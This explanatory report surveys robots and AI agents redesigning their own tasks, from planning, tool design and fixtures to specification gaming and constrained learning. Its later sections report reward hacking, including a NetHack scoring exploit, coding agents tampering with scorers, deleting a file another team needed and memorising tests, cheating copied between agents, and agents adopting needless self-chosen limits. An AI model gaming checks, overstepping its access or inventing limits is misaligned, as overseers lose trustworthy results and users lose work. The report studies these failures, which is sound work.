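| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Given one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than chance, when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt. Most failures achieve little and score low, so an attempt that opens any drawer scores higher than most of them. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace.

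Before training, engineers can therefore sort the starting policy's failures by type and check whether any type scores unusually well. This test correctly predicted the direction of the change in all nine studies where the researchers tried it. For the packing arm, a natural type to check would be a part that looks well seated but has cracked underneath.

Wan and colleagues propose another test for use during training. Engineers score the first and latest policies with the training detector, and again with a separate panel of checkers that the policy never trained on. They then calculate

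confirmed share of the gain = gain according to the panel ÷ gain according to the training detector

If the training detector records a gain of 30 percentage points but the panel records 15, the panel confirms only half the improvement. The packing arm's panel could include a person who opens a random sample of boxes each morning.

### What the robot needs, and who supplies it

People did much of the work that let ENPIRE's agents experiment alone. They also kept the robots running, and the paper thanks five people for operating the fleet. Physical upkeep is hard to avoid. In SEAR, for example, practice wore through some of the gripper pads.

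The agents contributed more to the experiment's memory. After the pin task they wrote a summary of what had worked, which helped agents in a new session learn to insert graphics cards. But a memory can also preserve bad lessons. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly successful tests on their real robot and traced 87 to limits, rules or motions that the agents had chosen themselves, typically after a single incident during practice. One agent had decided that the arm could reach only 0.49 metres, although tilting the gripper would have extended its reach to 0.56 metres.

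The table lists what the packing arm would need to redesign its own procedure. The last column is based on how ENPIRE divided the work.

| Requirement | What it could be on the packing arm | Do people still supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Six undamaged parts in every box, with the lid closed | Yes |
| Success detector | A scale, cameras and force readings | Partly: agents write it, but people label the examples and set the required accuracy |
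| Reset | Emptying the box and returning the parts to varied places in the bin | Partly: agents write it with feedback from people |
| Limits | A cap on force and a boundary for the arm's movements | Yes, though agents may help write the code |
| Diagnostic records | Video, positions and forces from every attempt | Partly: people provide the recording system, and agents decide what to examine |
| Memory | Notes on which grasps and paths failed, and why | Partly: agents write it, but people decide what carries over to a new task |
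| Robot time | Idle hours at night, with spare parts and working grippers | Yes |

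## Can a robot redesign the task itself, with new steps, tools or layout?

Claude Opus 5.5 added a step to the job when it wrote a program that pushed a bowl and a box out of the way before moving the plate. A robot could also change the order of the steps, the layout, the tools, or even the work that reaches it. Software can already compute all these kinds of changes, but people still decide which kinds to allow, and few of the designs come with success rates from real robots.

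Imagine a café robot that carries clean cups from a dishwasher to a shelf across the room.

| What changes | Example with the cups | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| The order or grouping of steps | Carry a cup in each hand | Simulation and real robots |
| The scene, before the main job starts | Stack the cups, then carry the stack | A real robot arm |
| The tools or fixtures | Design a tray with a hollow for each cup | Mostly simulation, with some printed tools on real arms |
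| Work before or after the robot's station | Have the person who loads the dishwasher use a portable rack | Software that reshapes parts so that real robots can assemble them |

### Reordering and batching steps

Task planning chooses the steps and their order, and motion planning finds a path the arm can follow for each step. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, give the example of putting a cup in a closed cabinet. Opening the cabinet first is a task-planning decision, while finding a path for the arm is a motion-planning problem. A sensible order of steps may still be physically impossible, for instance if the open door blocks the arm. Task-and-motion planning therefore searches over both together:

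1. People describe each action the robot can take, the conditions it needs and the effects it has. Grasping a cup needs an empty hand, for example, and leaves the hand full.
2. The planner finds a sequence of actions that should reach the goal. *Sampling-Based Methods for Factored Task and Motion Planning* (2018) calls this a plan skeleton, because it doesn't yet specify the exact positions and movements.
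3. The planner looks for values that work for the whole skeleton, such as a grasp on the cup that also lets the hand fit inside the cabinet.
4. If it finds none, it tries another skeleton.

Most planners complete the skeleton before checking the movements, according to *A Task-Motion Planning Framework Using Iteratively Deepened AND/OR Graph Networks* (2021), but some check each action as they add it.

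A planner like this accepts any plan that works. To get a better one, engineers give each action a number, such as the seconds it takes, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total.

Suppose the café robot takes 20 seconds per cup when it carries cups one at a time. With a tray, it takes 50 seconds to fetch, carry and put away the tray, plus 11 seconds per cup for loading and unloading. For n cups, the robot needs 20n seconds without the tray and 50 + 11n with it. Each cup on the tray saves 9 seconds against the fixed 50, so the tray is faster for six or more cups. Six cups take 116 seconds instead of 120, and 12 cups take 182 seconds instead of 240.

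A planner with these costs would switch to the tray on its own when there were enough cups, but only if someone had already listed the tray among the objects it can use and "carry the tray" among its actions. Without both entries, raising the costs would not make it use the tray.

The tray also makes breakages rarer but larger. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of dropping whatever it carries on each trip. With 12 cups, it breaks 0.12 cups per run on average under either plan. Without the tray, it breaks at least one cup in about 11% of runs, and hardly ever more than two. With the tray, it breaks nothing in 99% of runs and all 12 cups in the other 1%. That might be acceptable in a café with hundreds of spare cups, but a café with only 12 would have none left.

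A tray may also be harder to hold. If the robot drops it on 2% of trips, and each broken cup takes five minutes to sweep up and replace, the average time rises to 23 seconds per cup without the tray and 17 with it, plus the fixed 50 seconds. The tray then saves time only if there are at least nine cups.

A robot may use a tray only because it was told to. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for robots, carrying a tray to a coffee table is one of the assignments. In *Towards Plan Transformations for Real-World Pick and Place Tasks*, Kazhoyan, Niedzwiecki and Beetz (2018) describe software that comes closer to letting a robot choose the tray itself, because it lets a two-armed PR2 robot rewrite its own plan. The robot runs the plan in a fast simulation, and the software searches the record for patterns that match human-written rules. If several objects are going from one area to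 another, one rule has the robot carry them on a tray. Another has it carry an object in each hand, and a third has it leave a drawer open until it has taken everything it needs.

In a simulated test with three objects, the tray rule increased the number of actions by 75%. It reduced the distance driven by only 3% because the start and destination were close together. The rule checks whether the robot can use a tray, but not whether the tray would help. A planner that penalized slower plans could have rejected the tray.

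The two-handed rule did better, cutting the distance driven by 30% in 200 simulated runs with four objects, though failures rose from 6% to 10.5%. Kazhoyan and colleagues also tried the rules on a real PR2 to show that a physical robot could follow the rewritten plans.

Planners can also find steps that robots can do in parallel. *ScheduleStream* (2025) plans for several arms at once, and its schedules are on average half as long as those of a planner that schedules one action at a time.

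However, the quantity a planner minimizes has to match the goal. *cuRoboV2-Fast* (2026) points out that the shortest path isn't always the fastest, because the arm's motor limits may force it to move slowly along that path. Its planner accounts for those limits. On a pick-and-drop job, it reduced the average cycle time to 5.93 seconds, 34.6% less than its predecessor's.

### Rearranging the scene first

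In *The Busboy Problem* (Srinivas, Ganti and colleagues, 2023), a real robot arm cleared cups, bowls and cutlery from a table into a bin. The arm could stack one item on another and lift both, or pull two items together and grasp them at once. People wrote the rules for when it could do each. It could pull two items together only if nothing lay between them and the gripper could then hold both, and it could stack a dish only on one at least as wide.

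The table shows the results for 12 mixed items, with times averaged over three arrangements.

| Method | Items per trip | Time | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item at a time | 1.0 | 121.3 seconds | 1 |
| Stacking first | 2.0 | 111.3 seconds | 2 |
| Pulling together first | 1.6 | 102.1 seconds | 3 |

Stacking halved the number of trips but saved only 8% of the time, because stacking itself takes time. Stacking and pulling also made the robot less reliable. Across the 15 arrangements in the experiment, the robot failed once with single items, four times with stacking and nine times with pulling. In these failures it left items behind or knocked them off the table.

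Rearranging helps more when the trips are long. Stacking saves about six trips for 12 items, so each extra second per round trip adds about six seconds to the time saved. When Srinivas and colleagues imitated a more distant bin by adding pauses to each trip, stacking and pulling did much better than carrying single items.

### Designing a tool

A good tool is useless if the robot can't wield it, so recent systems design the tool and the movements together. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VLMgineer*, gave both jobs to a vision-language model. The model receives an image of the scene, the simulator's code and a description of the task. The system then works in rounds:

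1. The model proposes several tools made of simple shapes, and several sequences of arm positions for using each one.
2. A simulator tries every combination and scores it from 0 to 1.
3. The model sees the best combinations and designs new tools by changing one feature or combining parts of two tools.

In a task that involved gathering small balls, the first scoops let the balls bounce out, so later rounds added guardrails.

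In simulation, VLMgineer's tools scored on average 64.7% better across 12 tasks than tools a model made from people's written descriptions. On four of those tasks, they also scored 24.3% better than existing tools such as a spatula and a hockey stick. Both comparisons gave VLMgineer an advantage. The three people who wrote the descriptions had five minutes for each tool and couldn't revise it after a test, and the existing tools came from similar but different jobs.

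*RobotSmith* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to propose a tool and a second to check pictures of the design for faults until it finds none. It also plans how to use the tool with the commands grasp, move and release. An optimiser then adjusts the tool's dimensions and the movements together, testing 20 variations in each of 50 rounds.

Tools made for people often don't suit a robot's gripper. A robot arm struggles with a rolling pin, for example, so RobotSmith, a system that designs tools for robots, designed a flat board with a handle for pressing dough. Over nine simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 2.8% of the time with its bare gripper, 11.1% with tools from a library of existing objects, and 50% with RobotSmith's tools.

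The first designs rarely worked without adjustment. Success fell to 5% when the researchers left out adjusting the movements, and to 32% when they left out only adjusting the tool's shape. They also printed tools for holding a phone and shaping dough, and a real robot arm used both, but the main success rates are from simulation only.

Both systems start from what a model has learned about how tools look. *Robot Tool Design from Scratch via Behavior-Aware Hierarchical Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HOT that instead starts with only a handle and blocks of a few sizes. HOT scores each tool by how many milestones the tool reaches, such as touching a bolt and then turning it. It uses the results so far to estimate which partly built designs are most likely to lead to a working tool, then tests more tools built from them.

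Each of the four tasks allowed between 1.3 million and 56 million possible structures. HOT tested 9,800 random designs to calibrate its estimates, then found its first working tool within another 342 to 2,463 designs, depending on the task. For turning a bolt, it needed 12,263 designs in total, while random search typically needed about 766,000. The tools included both familiar shapes, such as a spoon and a claw hammer, and unfamiliar ones.

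The researchers printed some of the tools and mounted them on a real arm, which completed all four tasks: sweeping balls, scooping balls from water, turning a bolt, and driving in one nail and pulling out another. The arm replayed movements from the simulator, so the tests show that the tools work when everything starts in the expected place.

*Tool-Policy Co-Design for Powder Weighing in Laboratory Automation* (Radulov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best measurements on real hardware, for a spoon used to weigh powder in a chemistry laboratory. Software varied the spoon's depth and width and the heights of 14 small spikes around its rim. For each design, reinforcement learning trained a policy in simulation to tilt and shake the spoon, and the most promising designs got more training.

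In tests, a real arm tried to measure out 15 mg of each of seven powders, ten times per powder. The average error was 4.09 mg with a standard spoon and 2.23 mg with the new one. The standard spoon also had a policy trained for it, so training alone doesn't explain the improvement. With flour, the new spoon was still off by an average of 7.69 mg, about half the target. The simulator didn't include powders that clump.

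People also did much of the work, printing the spoon and tuning the scooping by hand so that it picked up a suitable amount. One search took almost eight days on four workstations. A robot could keep working during that time, but a new tool is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh the work of making, fitting and testing it.

### Fixtures and the layout of the cell

A fixture, or jig, holds a part in a known position so that the robot can pick it up the same way each time. *Fabrica* (2025) designs one automatically by working backwards from the assembly. It first plans how the gripper must hold each part when fitting it. It then orients each part in the fixture so that the gripper can get that grasp by reaching straight down, packs the parts closely while leaving the gripper enough room, and adds a hollow in the shape of each part. The robot can then fit each part without first putting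 it down and grasping it again.

*Shell-Type Soft Jig for Holding Objects during Disassembly* (2025) describes earlier programs that automatically design fixtures from standard blocks, clamps and supports. *Planning a Shared Modular Fixture Layout Across Robotic Disassembly Stages* (2026) addresses how one layout can serve several stages of a job.

Similar methods can arrange a whole workcell, the area containing the robot, its bins and its equipment, by trying different positions and scoring each layout. *Backward Layout Search for Sequence-Constrained Robotic Assembly* (2026) describes earlier work that scored layouts by whether the arm could reach every point, whether it would hit anything, how far apart the tasks were, and how freely the arm could move. In that work, people set the order of tasks and the software fitted the layout to it. *Digital Model-Driven Genetic Algorithm for Optimizing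 Layout and Task Allocation* (2025) also covers how to divide the work between people and robots.

These methods help engineers plan a cell. To use one itself, the packing arm would have to detect that reaching for the parts bin takes too long, measure the surrounding space, and either move the bin or ask someone to move it.

### Changing work at other stations

A robot's task is sometimes hard because of an earlier design decision, such as the shape of a part. In *On-Demand Robotic Assembly via Differentiable Geometric Part Repair*, Schlafly, Schaub and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a model designs a wooden object from a written request, and software then adjusts the pieces so that robots can assemble them. For 52 of 60 new requests, the system produced pieces that the robots could screw together, ten times the rate of earlier work. Two real arms built ten of the objects.

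This changes the work that reaches the robots, but the conditions were easy because the pieces were new and no other machine or worker already depended on their shape. On a working production line, a robot would also have to know what the task is for, predict how a change would affect others, and have permission to make it.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a task as a goal and constraints on how to reach it. An instruction rarely gives the whole goal or all the constraints. Suppose someone tells the café robot to put the cups on the shelf. If the purpose is to have them within the barista's reach, the robot could save time by leaving the loaded tray beside the coffee machine. If the purpose is to keep the counter clear, leaving the tray there would defeat it. The robot can't tell which purpose the person has in mind by looking at the cups, and there may be other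 requirements that nobody has mentioned.

Effects on other stations are also easy to miss, because the robot's own figures may improve while the line gets worse. Suppose the packing arm takes 30 seconds a box and is fed by a machine that delivers a set of parts every 28 seconds. The arm could pack a box in 26 seconds if the machine turned the parts the right way up, but that would add 5 seconds to the machine's cycle. The line can go no faster than its slowest station, so it would finish a box every 33 seconds. The arm's cycle would be 13% shorter, but output would fall from 2,000 boxes a day to about 1,818.

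To avoid designing tools that cause problems for other workers, a robot needs a model of the whole production line, including the people on it. VLMgineer, RobotSmith and HOT score a tool only on the robot's own task, so a tool would lose no points if the next worker couldn't clean or store it.

Finally, a robot may be able to make a change but not be authorized to. The packing arm is allowed to move parts within its fence, but not to reprogram the machine before it on the line or tell a worker to load the bin differently. It could propose the change, with its measurements and a prediction of the effect on the whole line, and let the people responsible for both stations decide. If nobody had suggested the idea to the robot, this would still count as its redesign, even though people approved it and carried it out.

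### Unitree's "self-evolving" robots

The Chinese robot maker Unitree has the much broader aim of developing AI that improves itself, as China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) reported in August 2026. The company's founder, Wang Xingxing, had introduced the idea at a lunch to mark its stock market listing. *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (陈, 2026) describes a plan to link searches of research papers, code generation, training in simulation, tests on real robots and feedback in a continuous loop.

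In October, Wang called this the company's most important project of the year. Российская газета's *Китайские инженеры привьют роботам саморазвитие* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the system would let humanoid robots write code, run simulations and improve their own performance. Wang expected AI models to take over most of the planning and debugging, so people would need to step in less. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* went further, describing robots that would improve without any input from human engineers.

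The loop is plausible because ENPIRE's agents already run much of it on real robot arms, though only on four tasks that people helped prepare. Unitree's system is still in development, so the announcements describe the company's plans rather than what its robots can do now.

The plan is also mainly about automating robot research, which would change how robots learn and what code they run. That could make a humanoid better at carrying cups without leading it to ask for a tray. To support the stronger claim, Unitree would need to publish results on a fixed set of tasks, including the number of times a person stepped in. To show task redesign as well, the tests would have to include jobs best done by changing the steps, tools or layout, without anyone telling the robot to do so.

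## How can a robot tell what about the job must not change?

Suppose the packing arm saves two seconds a box, or 67 minutes a day at 2,000 boxes, by letting go of the parts sooner. It used to lower each part to 2 cm above its place before opening the gripper, and now it drops the part from 20 cm. Every box passes the check, because the weight is right, the camera finds six parts in their places and the lid closes, but three weeks later customers start sending back cracked parts.

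A part that falls ten times as far lands with ten times the energy. If one part in 1,000 cracks as a result, the arm damages 12 parts a day, and about 250 have left the factory before anyone notices. The new method loses the factory money if each cracked part costs more than about five and a half minutes of the arm's time is worth. But the returned parts go to another department, and the arm's records include only the 67 minutes saved.

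The goal is for customers to get six working parts. The measure the factory uses in place of that goal is the box's weight, a camera image, a closed lid and the time per box. There is also an unstated requirement that nothing should hit the parts hard. Nobody needed to state it while the arm lowered the parts into place, because lowering also protected them. The arm's limits don't cover this requirement either, since a cap on the gripper's force has no effect once the gripper has let go.

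Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. A system scores well on the stated measure without doing what people wanted. This differs from an error by a success detector, because here the scale and the camera work correctly. No intention to cheat is needed. The arm tries many programs and keeps the fastest one that passes, which happens to crack parts.

### When a higher score can mean a worse result

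Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a measure hackable if a robot could switch from some method A to some method B so that

score(B) > score(A), but value(B) < value(A)

The score is the measured result, and the value is how good the outcome really is. For the packing arm, A is lowering the parts and B is dropping them.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because the robot can never get a higher score by cleaning fewer rooms.

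But that holds only while the robot has a short list of methods. Suppose it can also clean a room on some days and not on others. Cleaning the attic on 60% of days and nothing else scores 0.6 on average. Cleaning the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day scores only 0.5, but it gives the owner an average of 1.5 clean rooms a day instead of 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a robot can mix its actions in any proportion, any measure that ranks methods even slightly differently from the true goal is hackable, unless it gives every method the same score, which makes it useless. With a finite list of methods, some imperfect measures are safe, but the factory's measure may not be one of them.

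A wider search tends to find more gaps between a measure and a goal. Adding a method to the list can create a bad pair but can't remove one, and the number of pairs grows from 10 with five methods to 4,950 with 100. Suppose one candidate in 100 gets a top score by breaking an unstated requirement. The chance that a search includes such a method is about 5% with five candidates and 63% with 100. Having a coding agent try many different methods is therefore more likely to reveal a gap than refining an old method through practice.

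The definition is strict because a single bad pair violates it, even if a search would never find that pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test based on a starting policy, which for a factory would be the current procedure. Under this test, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the measure does worse on the true goal than the starting policy did. On the packing line, passing the check was correlated with undamaged parts while the arm lowered them, but not after it began to drop them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to correct a faulty reward and proves, under certain assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected reward passes this test. But to apply the test directly, the factory has to measure the true goal, which took three weeks in the example.

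### Cases from real machines and simulators

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Two of the most relevant took place on physical machines, though neither machine was a robot.

In work published in 2022, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller that holds plasma steady in a fusion reactor with magnetic coils. It succeeded, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists were afraid that the machine would eventually break and asked the team not to use the method again. A human engineer would have known to avoid those coils, but the controller had no such information. The team retrained it without access to those coils, and it then controlled the plasma without the strain.

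In the other case, from 2002, Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, on a reconfigurable board. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly but didn't oscillate stably. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of each test. A packing program developed on one line could likewise come to depend on something nobody regards as part of the job, such as vibration from the next machine that shakes the parts into place.

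In simulators, the gap is often an error in the physics. In 2020, simulated hide-and-seek players learned to ride on boxes because the software let them push themselves along without touching the ground. A program that relied on such an error would fail as soon as it ran on a real arm, so this kind of gaming is easier to catch than cracked parts.

Removing a rule can also leave a requirement unenforced. Researchers who train simulated robots to walk usually end an attempt when the torso drops too low. In 2024, a team removed this rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible. The humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule existed to save computing time and make learning easier, but it had also kept the robot on its feet.

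A stronger search can find a flaw in a task's scoring that weaker ones missed. In a task from the dungeon game NetHack, a player has to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. One learning agent achieved a record 40% success rate without leaving the first level. It ate a mould that made it hallucinate, so that monsters appeared as other characters at random, and the scoring code accepted a monster that looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had never found this trick. The developers suspected that their agent found it because it explored more thoroughly.

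Early success with a measure is limited evidence that it will stay reliable. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true result at first improved along with the score, then suddenly collapsed while the score kept rising. Having a person judge each attempt doesn't remove the problem, because people can mistake an attempt that only looks successful for a real success.

### How often coding agents cheat

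Tests on software tasks give some idea of how often the kinds of models that now write robot programs take such shortcuts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below range from 0.8% to 62.8%, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

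| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. A packing arm that moved a parts bin without considering the person who refills it would make a similar mistake.

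If these rates applied to robot programs, a factory that ran 50 searches a year could expect about two cases of cheating with Opus 5.5 and about 31 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. But they may not apply. Physical work is harder to fake in one respect, because the part has to be in the box, but the checks on it are often weaker than software tests. The measured rates may also be too low. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

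Passing the available tests can also be weak evidence that a program works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the hidden tests, which used the features together. Almost all the programs did well on the visible tests. Their scores on the hidden tests were at most 21 percentage points lower for tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but up to 100 points lower for tasks that needed more than 25,000 lines. Letting the agents search for longer didn't reliably close the gap.

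Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. This seems too broad, because an agent that tries and fails to make the features work together produces the same gap. Some cases were clearly reward hacking, though. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. A packing program could likewise pass separate tests of grasping, placing and closing the lid but fail to pack a whole box.

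Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough and had no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated. Among those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Rejecting the cheat offered only limited protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down.

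This is a concern for systems such as ENPIRE, in which agents read and copy one another's code. Records of ordinary failures are useful, but Vaid's results suggest removing cheats from the shared record, because other agents may copy them even if they are labeled "rejected".

### Constraints instead of a single score

The factory could add damage to the arm's score, but it would have to weight the damage correctly. Suppose the score subtracts 1 for each second and 100 for each cracked part. Dropping the parts gains 2 points a box by saving time and loses an average of 0.6 to cracks, so the arm will still drop them. Lowering the parts would score better only if the penalty exceeded 333 points per cracked part.

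Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the requirement separate from the score:

maximise the expected score, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

Designers can set a limit on something the robot should avoid, such as the number of hard impacts its arm makes. Once the arm reaches the limit, no gain in speed can justify another impact. In practice, training often subtracts a multiple of this count from the robot's score. Software can hold the count near the limit by adjusting the multiple during training, but a fixed multiple only adds another penalty to the score.

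In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or put a rug over it, and its score counted the squares that looked clean to a sensor. Trained on that score alone, it covered two patches of dirt and took nothing to the bin. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still holding some at the end. The retrained robot covered nothing and took two of the four units of dirt to the bin. Both robots got the same final score from the sensor, so the score alone couldn't distinguish them.

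In this small world, the cost measures the gap exactly:

apparent cleaning = real cleaning + cost

A hard limit of one unit on the cost would keep real cleaning from ever being more than one unit below apparent cleaning, but the fixed penalty in the experiment gives no such guarantee. The robot also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the software accidentally overwrote these demonstrations and real cleaning fell back towards its original level, so the penalty probably wasn't enough without them.

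Osei's penalties targeted two known tricks on one fixed layout. Constraints in general have this weakness, because someone has to know what to forbid. After the first returns, the factory could ban drops of more than 2 cm, but the arm might then throw the parts or let them slide too fast. A limit on how fast a part may be moving when it hits something would cover dropping, throwing and sliding. A limit of 0.7 metres per second would allow a drop of about 2.5 cm. Limits on what happens to the part cover more methods than limits on how the arm moves, and they leave the arm freer to find good methods.

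### Penalties for side effects

A robot can also learn to avoid large changes in general, without a list of forbidden ones. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes comparing the situation after each action with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot loses points for every situation that its action has made harder or impossible to reach. Cracking a part would bring a penalty because the part can't become whole again, but putting it in a box would bring hardly any because someone can take it out.

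However, the calculation includes only changes that the robot can detect or predict. If its cameras can't see a crack and its model of the world doesn't include cracking, the arm gets no penalty for dropping parts. The penalty also applies to irreversible changes that people want. If the packing arm's job included gluing the lid shut, a strong enough penalty would teach it to leave every box open.

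### Inferring aims from people's behaviour

People often follow requirements they never state, and a robot might learn these requirements by watching people work. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. If workers always lower parts slowly, even though dropping them would be quicker, the method may assign a high reward to gentle handling.

The same behaviour can fit several aims. The workers may lower parts slowly because the parts are fragile, or because someone once taught them to. Suppose a worker would lower a part slowly 95% of the time if it were fragile and 60% of the time if it weren't. If the two explanations start out equally likely, seeing the worker do it once raises the chance that the part is fragile from 50% to only 61%. Watching the same worker pack another hundred boxes adds little, because the worker would repeat a habit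 too. Watching on a day when the line is running late would be more informative. If the worker hurries everything except the lowering, doing it slowly probably serves a purpose.

An inferred aim, like a written one, can also be hackable. Skalse and colleagues suggest using learned rewards to help train a policy, but not as a complete specification for a robot to optimise. They add that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

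### Asking when unsure

If a robot can ask a person, the difficulty is knowing when to ask. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, which uses a statistical rule to decide. Suppose someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal.

1. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability.
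2. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
3. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from example situations in which people have already marked the right answer. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the software sets the threshold at the level the right answer reached in 341 examples. In new situations of the same kind, the right answer will be among the options at least 85% of the time on average. If people answer correctly when asked, the robot's plans will be right at least that often. In tests on simulated and real robots, KnowNo met its targets while needing 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives.

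The guarantee depends on new situations resembling the examples, but a robot looking for a different method deliberately moves away from familiar ones. The model can also be confidently wrong. If dropping the parts has passed every check so far, the model may give it a probability close to 1, and the arm won't ask.

Asking about every idea would also be impractical. ENPIRE's agents tried 86 ideas in about three hours, so they would have asked a question about every two minutes. The packing arm could ask only about methods it was about to adopt and describe what had changed, for example that the parts now fall 20 cm instead of 2 cm. The question also has to reach someone who can answer it, since a line worker may not know how brittle the parts are, while the engineer who designed them probably does.

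### How much of the old method to keep

To be safe, a factory could make the robot keep every step of the old method. In ASPIRE's test with the upright book, that would have ruled out knocking the book flat, which was part of the best solution. The simulator counted the new method as a success, which would be right for most books, but knocking over a rare book might be as bad as cracking a part.

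Many steps in an old procedure are just habits. If the packing arm pauses above each part, the pause may be left over from a careful demonstrator and safe to remove, or it may give a swinging part time to settle. The movement is the same either way, so the arm can't find the reason by studying its own program. It has to ask whoever introduced the pause, look for a record of past failures, or remove the pause and see what happens.

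The arm should therefore experiment more freely when a mistake would show sooner. If it removes the pause and parts start to jam, it finds out within minutes and can put the pause back. If it starts dropping parts and customers notice the damage after three weeks, it has already packed 42,000 boxes. The arm could reasonably test removing the pause by itself, within its force limits. Before it tries dropping parts, it should ask someone who knows them, and the factory should find a quicker way to detect damage, such as inspecting a sample for cracks every day.

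The arm could still misjudge which changes are safe to test, because lowering a part seems to be only a way to put it in place. People can make this less likely by recording the reason for each step when they write or demonstrate the procedure. They won't think of every reason, but "lower slowly, the corners chip" takes a few seconds to write and would have been enough here.

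## Do the improvements last, carry over and build on one another?

Most of what a robot learns depends on conditions that can change. A note such as "lower slowly, the corners chip" is useful until the factory switches to a tougher part, and after that it only slows the arm down. A robot also loses some of what it has learned when it learns something else.

### How robots lose what they have learned

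A policy's skills all depend on the same numbers in one network, so adjusting those numbers for a new task can spoil an old one. If the packing arm spends a week learning to grasp a transparent part, it may get worse at grasping the black part it had mastered. Engineers usually protect against this with replay, which mixes recordings of old tasks into the new training data. Large pretrained policies also seem to need less protection. In simulated tests by Luo and colleagues, these policies forgot far less than small policies trained from scratch, and replay sometimes eliminated the forgetting. Skills that seemed lost came back quickly with further training.

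Stored programs don't degrade on their own, but they become less reliable when something around them changes. In round 36 of the 123-round study *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, a fix to how the robot found the top shelf of a fridge passed every test and worked well in use. The problem returned later, when the robot's other programs had changed and it saw the fridge from different positions. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) tracked a robot agent's skills over 15 rounds of revision. The agent's success at grasping a plate reached ten out of ten in rounds 10 and 11 and later fell to six, though some of that drop could be chance.

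Changing a robot's gripper can make some of what it has learned wrong and leave the rest useful. Suppose the packing arm has learned to squeeze a part with 8 newtons and, if the part slips, to let go, back away and grasp again. If the new gripper has softer pads, the force may be wrong, but the recovery still makes sense. Luo and colleagues recommend storing each improvement with the conditions it relies on, so that the system can determine whether to reuse, adapt, retest or retire it. This is easier with a program than with a policy, where the force and the recovery are mixed in the same neural network.

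### Why a robot's own data stop helping

Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) found that robots' own data often bring only modest gains, which level off and can reverse. Luo and colleagues suggest that the gains level off because many systems train only on successful attempts, which increasingly show what the policy can already do. At 60% success, the packing arm would record 1,200 good boxes a day, and at 98% it would record 1,960. But most of the extra recordings would repeat grasps it has mastered, and the system would discard the 40 remaining failures, which contain most of what it still has to learn. In Mirchandani's study, demonstrations that started from the robot's failures helped more. Another experiment compared two sets of recordings from equally successful policies, and the set with more recoveries from mistakes was better for training.

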